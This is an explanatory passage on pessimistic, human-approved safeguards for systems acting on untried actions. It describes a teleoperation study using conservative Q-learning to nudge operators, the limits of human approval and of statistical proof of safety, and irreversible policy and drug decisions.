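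People can also approve or carry out the first attempt, as they do for the pessimistic agent with a mentor. *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses pessimism to advise a person who stays in control. It applies conservative Q-learning to recordings of successful and failed remote operation to give each command a cautious score. The operator feels nothing while the score is high, but when it drops, motors in the control arm push gently toward a safer movement. The system improved success rates and reduced the operators' workload. The motors might also push against a good movement that nobody had recorded, but the operator can push back and make it anyway.

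Approval is weaker protection when the reviewer can't foresee the result, which will often be the case for ideas beyond human experience. A successful first attempt doesn't show that an action is safe either. To show with 95 percent confidence that an action causes serious harm less than once in 1,000 uses, people need about 3,000 uses without harm.

Some decisions have none of these safeguards. A government considering an untried change to its banking rules can't undo a bank run. Its economic models are based on how people behaved under the old rules, no program can check whether the change was right, and the experts who would approve it have never seen it work. A preventive drug whose side effects take 20 years to appear poses the same problem, since thousands of people may be taking it by then. A small pilot helps if harm shows up early and stays within the pilot. Otherwise, loosening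 the penalty only lets the system act on its guess, and tightening it limits the system to what people have already tried.
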